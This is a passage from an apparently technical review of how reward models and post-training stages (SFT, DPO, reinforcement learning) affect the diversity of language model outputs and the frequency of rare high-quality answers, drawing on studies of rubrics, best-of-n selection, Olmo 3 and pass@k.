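A small advantage in quality is also enough to outweigh a bias of this size. In the 200-token example, the million-times-rarer answer loses about 0.04 points of reward, which a true preference of 51 to 49 in its favour would cancel. So the HelpSteer result is decent evidence that raters choose the more typical of two equally good answers, but weak evidence that they mark down brilliant ones. The same penalty applies to unusual harmful answers.

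### Accuracy among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked where in the range of quality a reward model's mistakes do the most damage. Suppose someone ranks all the reference model's answers to a prompt by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model uses the same scale but puts some answers in the wrong place. At a given $\beta$, the KL divergence from the reference model is then the same whatever the mistakes are, and the average true rank after training is

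$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,t(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)\propto e^{u/\beta}$$

where $t(u)$ is the true rank of the answer that the reward model places at $u$. The weights $w(u)$ add up to 1, and high scores get most of the weight. At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of the scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half carries less than 1%. Confusing a bad answer with a terrible one therefore hardly affects the trained model. In their calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest still came close to the best achievable win rate once training had moved the model a moderate distance.

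Their measure of success is average quality, which can stay high even when the best answers become much rarer. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order of the top 10%. At $\beta=0.01$, the formula gives a trained model whose answers beat 91% of the reference model's on average, compared with 99% with a perfect reward model. But the very best answers become about 220 times rarer than before training, whereas a perfect reward model would have made them about 100 times more common.

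Zhang, Wang and colleagues then measured how well rubric-based rewards judge high-quality answers. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a prompt, such as whether an answer to a medical question names the correct diagnosis. A model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the first rubrics from the prompts alone, then refined them after seeing pairs of answers from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or from stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 prompts, they counted how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, on which answer was better.

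| How the rubric was made | Agreement, high-reward pairs | Agreement, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four pairs of great, varied answers | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The gap of 20 to 26 percentage points fits the idea that rewards identify bad answers better than they rank the best, but it probably overstates the difference. Ties count as disagreements, and two strong answers are more likely to meet all the same criteria, so 40% is not necessarily worse than guessing. If a third of the high-reward pairs were ties, the rubric would have been right on 60% of the others. In addition, the high-reward pairs come from Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, while the low-reward pairs come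 from its base model, whose answers may vary more in quality. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the numbers measure agreement with one model's opinion.

A reversal makes an excellent answer rarer relative to a merely good one, whereas a tie leaves their ratio unchanged. The agreement rates don't distinguish ties from reversals. Also, "high-reward" here means good by the standard of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far short of a one-in-a-million discovery.

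### Answers that people rate about equally

Many open-ended questions have several good answers, and people disagree about which is best. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected unusually dense ratings for such questions. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers on a five-point scale, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs. Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with the scores of six leading reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with how probable 56 language models found each answer. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three of the paper's central results, all of them about how alike models' answers are.)

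The model scores tracked human ratings less well among answers of similar quality, and even less well where raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally on average, so training favours one of them for no good reason, and favours it strongly when $\beta$ is small.

Part of the drop is statistical, however, because correlation falls when the range of quality narrows, even if the reward model is as accurate as before. If its scores correlate at 0.7 with human ratings, the same errors give a correlation of about 0.44 among answers whose quality varies half as much. The finding also doesn't show which answers the reward model underrates. Arbitrary errors would reduce variety too, but they would sometimes favour the unusual answer, so they wouldn't amount to a systematic bias against rare excellence.

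### Choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-n selection is a cleaner test, because researchers can use problems with known answers and see whether the highest-scoring sample is right. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write its accuracy as

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average correctness of answers whose score has rank $u$, with $u=1$ at the top. As $n$ grows, the winner comes from ever higher ranks. With 64 samples, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. More samples can make the result worse only if $Q$ bends downwards somewhere, meaning that higher scores start to go with lower correctness.

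Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of checkable tasks, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions involved the same set of programming problems. In the worst case, with the reward model InternLM2-7B, the top-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. In a separate test with 256 answers per maths problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer.

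These results are fairly good news for reward models. Failures among the top scores were uncommon, and ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure designed for the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of samples would help. But the top eighth of 32 answers is only four answers, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can rule out a failure at larger sample sizes.

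A much larger sample looks worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, in mathematics and programming, with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates, because the highest scores in a big enough sample belong to whichever group varies more. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly $n^\star$ samples, with

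$$\log n^\star=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. The result is very sensitive to $\sigma$. If the means are one point apart and $\sigma_w$ is 1, the crossover comes at about 260 samples when $\sigma_c$ is 0.7, and at about 270,000 when it is 0.8.

In the analysis by Kwa and colleagues, light-tailed errors looked fairly safe only if they were independent of true value. Here the errors are larger for wrong answers, which is enough to make the top scores misleading. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result, in which selection can do worse than picking at random.

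In the real data, the chance that the sample contained a correct answer rose quickly with $n$, while the accuracy of the reward model's choice often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. So the reward model often failed to pick a correct answer when the sample contained one.

The formula for $n^\star$ also leaves out how rare correct answers are, and rarity makes selection much harder. Suppose one answer in a sample of 10,000 is correct and the wrong answers' scores follow a bell curve. The correct answer has to score about 3.8 standard deviations above the average wrong one to have an even chance of coming first. If half the answers were correct, a slight advantage in score would be enough for a correct one to come first more often than not. A reward model can therefore be adequate for ordinary answers and nearly useless for finding a rare success, even if it has no bias against unusual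 text.

### Judging research proposals

A computer can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, but it can't check most research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

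Researchers judging alone agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. An ordinary preference dataset collected this way would contain almost no usable signal about research quality. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others ranged down to about 41%, and most were indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were then among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

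Some of the errors had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

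The human standard also has weaknesses. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, about six minutes each, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The filtering matters more for rare excellence, because it removes proposals on which experts split, and these may well include unconventional ideas of great value. The models therefore did badly on comparatively easy cases, and the test provides little evidence about their performance on hard ones.

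Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect measure of quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark of how well models anticipate the research that people later publish, acknowledges that a proposal matching no later paper could be a valuable direction that the field missed. But in a blinded comparison, experts judged unmatched AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers, so most of these AI proposals were probably not valuable directions that the field missed.

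Models also have trouble recognising bad work when they judge research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could separate sound from unsound proposals in a set of 327 labelled by experts. On average, the models approved 91% of the sound proposals but also 65% of the unsound ones. A much stricter prompt raised the share of unsound proposals they caught from 35% to 85%. However, a combined accuracy measure that gives equal weight to sound and unsound proposals rose only from 49% to 57%, so the stricter judges must also have rejected many sound proposals. If these judgements were used as rewards, the stricter prompt would let fewer bad ideas through but penalise more good ones.

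### Better rubrics, experts and checkers

These failures need not be permanent, and several of the same studies measured improvements. In *Chasing the Tail*, refining rubrics on great answers raised agreement among high-reward pairs from 40% to as much as 49%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric and compared the results with Qwen3-8B. On medical questions, the win rate rose from 21.7% with the first rubrics to 34.4% with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of great answers. The score on HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts, rose from 0.30 to 0.35, and the win rate in finance rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. Training could also run much longer with the refined rubrics before quality started to fall.

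In one of their examples, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied under the first rubric. Comparing them led to a new criterion, that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two met it. This method requires someone to have the excellent answer already, so that a model can work out what makes it better. It works well for teaching a small model what a larger one can do, but it is harder to apply to an idea that no model or person has had yet. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from adding 5,000 answers from stronger models to the training data of an ordinary reward model, although other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million.

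Expert judgement improves with effort too. In TASTE, discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, and the two-point gap in scores raised it further. More reasoning raised Claude Fable 5 from 48% to 60%, but none of the other four models Baig and colleagues tested improved with more reasoning in both formats.

When a reward model is a poor selector, drawing fewer samples can help. On the six failing combinations in the programming tests, Gui and colleagues gained about nine percentage points by capping the number of samples, which avoids the reward model's worst mistakes. But in most of those cases the best number was one or two, which is too few to have a realistic chance of finding a one-in-10,000 answer.

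A proof checker or a good test suite avoids that trade-off, because ten thousand wrong attempts don't make the right one harder to identify. Yano and colleagues plot one curve for a perfect selector and another for a reward model. The gap between them directly measures how much a checker would improve on the reward model, and it often widens as the sample grows. Checking a hypothesis usually takes an experiment, and someone still has to decide which hypotheses to test.

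## Comparisons of models before and after each training stage

Researchers measure the effect of a training stage by sampling answers to the same prompts before and after it and comparing them. A reward model's scores indicate only which answers training should favour.

### From anecdotes to experiments

In 2022, users of OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 models noticed that the models kept giving the same few answers. When asked for a random number, for example, the models strongly favoured certain numbers. Many of the examples came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained by SFT, partly on sampled answers that labellers had rated highly. Many users had blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training that uses a reward model. A reply in 2023 reported that the effect was weaker in text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, so RLHF did not seem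 to be a special cause.

Some loss of variety was also intended. A base model that treats a statement as 80% likely to be true may answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest, whereas a good assistant would say "probably" every time. Other losses had no such justification. In *ChatGPT Is Fun, but It Is Not Funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for 1,008 jokes, and 25 jokes made up over 90% of the results. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving every user the same highest-scoring joke.

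Kirk and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 120,000 posts and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They then sampled 16 summaries per post from each version for 500 posts. RLHF clearly reduced the variety of wording and of meaning. It made no meaningful difference to a third measure of variety, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's.

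Summaries of different posts also resembled one another more after RLHF, although this effect was much smaller. Best-of-16 selection with the same reward model did not have this effect, so the reward model alone cannot explain it. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising $\beta$ did not help either. It lowered quality, as expected, but it also lowered the variety of answers to a single prompt, whereas at the exact optimum a higher $\beta$ increases that variety.

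Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF versions of a model trained to follow general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones. They also used the SFT model as their baseline, so the comparison could not detect any diversity that SFT itself had removed.

Other studies used tasks that call for varied answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on random numbers, games such as rock-paper-scissors, and creative writing. The models with preference training favoured the number 7 and became almost fully predictable in some game positions. Predictable players are easier to beat at rock-paper-scissors, so the loss of variety made the models worse at the task. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, had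 models simulate groups of people and compared the spread of their answers with human data. No model matched human diversity, and models with preference training generally showed less of it than versions with only instruction tuning. These tests measure the ordinary spread of answers, though, and a model that does poorly on them may still be able to produce rare, high-value outputs.

### Following Olmo 3 through its training

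In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, the three stages of the "Think" line, the three stages of an "Instruct" line that answers without writing out its reasoning, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, general instructions, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 answers per prompt. For the Think models, the researchers compared only the final answers, not the reasoning before them.

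The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of variety came before the model was trained on any preference data. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model trained to imitate two similar models will probably write like them. The Instruct line used a broader set of sources and kept more variety after SFT. DPO then removed over a third of the variety that remained. On one set of news summaries, the diversity score was 0.45 for the base model, 0.28 after SFT and 0.08 after DPO.

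So preference training can remove a lot of variety when the earlier stages have left some. The 38% loss in the table reflects two rounds of SFT. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT model, which had already lost 62%, and its own SFT restored 24 points. DPO might act differently on a model that had gone straight from pretraining to broad SFT data. The two lines also differ in their preference pairs and in whether the training answers include reasoning, so the comparison cannot show that the number of sources caused the difference. All 13 models are also the same size.

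Preference training did not always reduce the diversity of answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, preference training with DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity from 0.105 to 0.141. Training on verifiable rewards then cut it to 0.078, a drop equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

The RL-Zero models improved much less than the finished Think model, so their 93% is a weaker argument for skipping SFT and DPO than it appears. On GSM8K they got between 50% and 61% of single answers right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. A judge model rated their stories about the same as the base model's. Part of the variety probably survived because this training changed the models so little.

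The variety lost was mainly in meaning. For the Think model's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Yet the judge preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Average quality rose a great deal, but we can't tell from a pairwise win rate whether the base model's best story in a thousand was better than anything the trained model would write.

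### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will look less diverse even if it keeps every correct approach. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring the average semantic distance among all 16 answers, and then among only the correct ones. If both distances fall by the same amount, the whole loss is narrowing among correct answers. If the distance among correct answers doesn't fall, training has removed only errors.

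By their account, narrowing makes up 83% of the loss of diversity on IFEval, which tests instructions such as length limits, and 57–64% in mathematics. The share is 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. But their published average scores give higher shares for MBPP and IFEval. On MBPP, the Think model's diversity fell by 0.202 among all answers and by 0.132 among correct ones, which gives a share of 65%. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct on MBPP and 91–95% on IFEval. Most of the loss on IFEval is narrowing by either calculation, but it is unclear whether the loss on MBPP is mostly narrowing or mostly removed errors.

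Poor answers can add a lot to a diversity score. When the Think model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning first, its semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, but the share of its summaries that beat a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that switching off reasoning never restores diversity. Their scores for summaries contradict this, although the extra variety was not useful.

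Even real narrowing doesn't have to make success rarer. A model that knew three ways to solve a problem and now uses only one can still solve it. A more direct measure is pass@16, averaged over the problems in a task:

| Task | Base | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 75.6% | 83.2% | 81.6% | 81.2% | 78.8% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
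| Geometry | 50.3% | 61.0% | 54.9% | 63.3% | 59.5% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| IFEval | 74.1% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.9% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| MBPP | 54.0% | 54.8% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 52.8% | 58.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.0% | 73.6% | 84.5% | 76.2% | 74.5% | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 28.5% | 24.0% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 21.5% | 13.8% | 19.3% |

On four of the six tasks, both finished models solved more problems within 16 attempts than the base model, even though they had lost about two-thirds of the base model's semantic diversity. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is the clear exception. There, the finished models were less likely than the base model to give a correct answer even once in 16 attempts, and a majority vote over their 16 answers was right less often than a single answer.

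The DPO columns are the most direct evidence on preference training. DPO lowered pass@16 in ten of the twelve comparisons with the SFT model before it. Five of those drops are under two points, which could easily be chance with about 500 problems. In the other five, accuracy on single answers also fell, so DPO seems to have made the models slightly worse at these tasks rather than trading rare successes for reliability.

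MBPP does show signs of such a trade-off. The finished Instruct model solved 38% of the problems with one attempt, while the base model solved 24%. With 16 attempts, the base model was slightly ahead. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the base model's lead keeps growing.

### Counting only the answers worth having

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity matters only among answers that are good enough to use. They define effective semantic diversity as the number of distinct valid answers divided by the number of answers sampled:

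$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid answers}}{K}$$

To measure this without a human or model judge, they turned 108 programming problems into open-ended tasks. Each prompt describes a function's input but not what the function should compute. A program is valid if it runs without an error and returns something on every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on every test. Versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 from different training stages each wrote 32 programs per task.

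The preference-trained models were much less varied than the SFT and base models by an ordinary measure of diversity, but about 1.3 standard deviations more varied than the base models by effective semantic diversity. Although their valid programs were more repetitive than those of the SFT models, they wrote so many more valid programs that the number of different ones still went up.

For example, suppose a model can produce ten acceptable ideas for a task. Before training, it produces each idea 2% of the time, and the other 80% of its answers are useless in many different ways. After training, it produces three of the ideas 25% of the time each and the other seven 3% of the time each, and the remaining 4% of its answers are useless.

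| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random answers differ | 99.6% | 81% |
| Chance that two acceptable answers share an idea | 10% | 21% |
| Different acceptable ideas expected in 16 answers | 2.8 | 5.7 |

After training, the answers are less varied and the acceptable ones repeat twice as often, but someone who reads 16 of them finds twice as many usable ideas. If the example also included a brilliant idea that appeared once in 10,000 answers before training and once in a million afterwards, that idea would become 100 times rarer, but no figure in the table would change noticeably. Effective diversity is therefore a practical measure for ordinary use, but it captures almost nothing about the upper tail.

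The programming experiment also sets a low standard for quality. A function that returned zero for every input would count as valid, so the result is about working programs rather than excellent ones.

The gain from preference data is less certain than the comparison with base models suggests. The difference between SFT and DPO in the programming tasks was small and could be due to chance ($p=0.27$). The clear gain over SFT came from models trained with reinforcement learning, and all matched pairs in that comparison belong to the Tülu 3 family. Those models' reinforcement learning stage uses verifiable rewards and comes after DPO, so the gain cannot be attributed to preference training.

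For stories, a program cannot check validity. Shypula and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1-mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs, and gave each pair a score by multiplying the two qualities by the difference between the stories. These are averages over three styles of prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and the Tülu 3 models trained from it, with all scores out of 100:

| Stage | Quality | Difference between stories | Quality-weighted diversity |
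|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Final | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled the quality-weighted score. DPO then made the stories much better but also much more alike, and these changes cancelled out in the score. Across all the matched models, SFT and DPO both average about 16.9, so the underlying scores don't support the significant gain from DPO over SFT that Shypula and colleagues report on stories.

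The cancellation also depends on the formula. The score multiplies the qualities of both stories, so doubling the quality of every story quadruples the score. A reader who wants one outstanding story and a publisher who wants thirty different decent ones would each weigh quality and variety differently.

Together, the two experiments on code and stories provide good evidence that post-training increases the number of different usable answers in a small sample. They provide little evidence that preference training increases this number beyond SFT, but they show no loss relative to SFT either.

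### Models that vary too much

A fall in diversity is only a problem if the earlier level was right. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people. Let $C$ be the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If answer $y$ has probability $p(y)$ among people and $q(y)$ in the model, then

$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2,\qquad C(q)=\sum_y q(y)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

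When $R=2$, the model effectively gives half as many different answers as people do. When $R$ is below 1, the model's answers are more varied than people's, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, all already instruction-tuned. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. For programming, the researchers replaced exact matches with a similarity score based on code structure and compared the models' programs with human-submitted solutions that had passed the tests. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, with median ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64.

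The extra variety of the Qwen models may not be useful. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, while the models' programs only had to be syntactically valid Python. Programs can be wrong in many different ways, as the Olmo 3 results suggest, so a model that makes more mistakes could look more varied than people without producing a wider range of correct programs.

Further SFT on human answers moved all four models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio was within 10% of 1. Smaller amounts could move a model away from the human level. On one survey, a few examples raised the ratio to 2.2 for the model that had started closest to the human level, before more data brought it back down.

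SFT therefore does not have to make a model uniform. It moves the model towards the variety of its training data, and the difference between Olmo 3's two SFT stages fits this pattern: imitating two models reduced diversity, and imitating a broader set of sources brought some of it back. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong the level of variety can be when the model fits its data well:

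$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

However, the limit does little to protect rare answers. The formula squares each probability, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 contributes only $10^{-8}$ to $C$. A model could lose thousands of such answers and still match the human value of $C$ almost exactly.

### What 16 samples can detect

An answer with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 samples, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 1.6% chance. For any single prompt, these experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about answers rarer than about 1 in 100.

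Pooling answers across prompts helps a little. With 500 prompts, a task yields 8,000 answers per model, so a type of answer with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 would appear about eight times. If training halved that frequency, it would appear about four times, a difference that could easily be chance. Measuring the change would also require scoring every answer and counting the exceptional ones, but the studies of Reddit summaries and Olmo 3 averaged the distances between answers instead. Removing an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 changes such an average by at most about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

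The sampling settings also hide rare answers. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If one token is 100 times less likely than another at the standard temperature of 1, it is about 2,150 times less likely at 0.6. They also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held up to 5% of the probability. They found that the lower temperature made little difference to the base model's average diversity, but that average can stay nearly the same even if the rarest answers disappear from the sample.

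These experiments count wrong answers, invalid programs and weak stories, but they don't measure rare harmful outputs such as dangerous instructions. A sample of 8,000 answers would also be far too small to reliably catch a harm that occurs once in a million answers.

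## Repeated sampling on problems with checkable answers

Rare successes are easiest to see in mathematics and programming, because a program can identify a correct answer however many wrong ones surround it. This makes larger samples worthwhile. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100 usually doesn't appear in 16 samples, but it appears in 256 samples 92% of the time. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in 256 samples 23% of the time.

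In these experiments, a rare success is a correct answer to a problem that the model usually gets wrong. Pass@k counts an original solution the same as a routine one, and most of the problems are exam or competition questions with known answers. The experiments therefore measure a proxy for rare high-value outputs.

Most of these studies also concern training on verifiable rewards, not preference training. Both kinds of training push a model towards sampled answers that score well, and both change a network that also answers every other prompt, so losses that arise this way could occur in either. But these studies use checkers, so they cannot detect losses caused by a learned, biased reward. None of them runs the large-sample test on models trained on preferences alone. The closest evidence is still the DPO stage of Olmo 3, which lowered pass@16 in ten of twelve comparisons, but 16 attempts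 are too few to show much about rare answers.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and versions that other teams had trained directly from them by reinforcement learning. Each model answered every problem between 128 and 1,024 times.

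With one attempt per problem, the trained models were ahead. As the number of attempts $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems at $k=128$. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems, one trained model started nearly 30 percentage points ahead but ended up behind.

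A crossing like this happens only when some problems get easier and others get much harder. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before training, and afterward solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH set and kept another 821 for testing. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The figures below are percentages.

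| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They highlight that training pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, but that comparison starts at step 150. On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by about 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

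Their claim that base models consistently do better at large $k$ is also too strong given some of their own results. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH500, an easier test, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test problems.

At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, an accurate checker never makes a correct answer rarer, so the losses must come from how training proceeds. These runs had no KL penalty. Adding a weak one ($\beta=0.001$) left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, the opposite of what the optimum would suggest. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, which fits the idea that small samples miss rare correct answers. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's closed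 only part of the gap between them.

Yue and colleagues conclude that every line of reasoning a trained model uses already exists in the base model. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of programming problems, training added one solved problem and removed four. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this for only 16 answers to each of two problems. The evidence supports the narrower claim that these training runs added very few solvable problems. SFT on worked answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised pass@k above the base model's at every $k$, so rare successes can become more common when the training data contain solutions that the model would hardly ever write itself.

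### Trained models that stay ahead

The crossing does not always occur. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems from six fields. On AIME 2024, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at $k=64$, but the larger base model did not catch up at any $k$ they tested.

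On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues, both trained models stayed ahead. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains few such puzzles, so reinforcement learning had to build the skill rather than bring out an existing one. The Guru models scored 39 and 45 out of 100 on the puzzles, while models of the same two sizes that other teams had trained on mathematics or science scored about 1 or less. Part of that gain may come from learning the answer format the checker expects. Not having learned that format would also hold a base model back at large $k$.

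Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found gains from reinforcement learning at every $k$ they tested, from 8 to 128. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on a large set of DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the gains are over that model rather than a base model. On AIME 2025, the gain shrank from 8.3 points at $k=8$ to 1.2 points at $k=128$, about a third of one problem. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, the gain was still 5 points at $k=128$.

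On each of two versions of LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved more than ten problems that the SFT model had failed in all 128 attempts. Some of these could be luck, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 128 fails 128 times in a row 37% of the time. The starting point doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Yue and colleagues, because they also tested a programming model that began from SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers and report the usual crossing.

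### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and the chance of this grows with the number of attempts, $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would hit the right one 12% of the time in 128 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. The paper's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem in the set when allowed 8,192 attempts. Guessing uniformly among the 30 values would have a 97% chance of hitting the right answer to each problem within 100 attempts.

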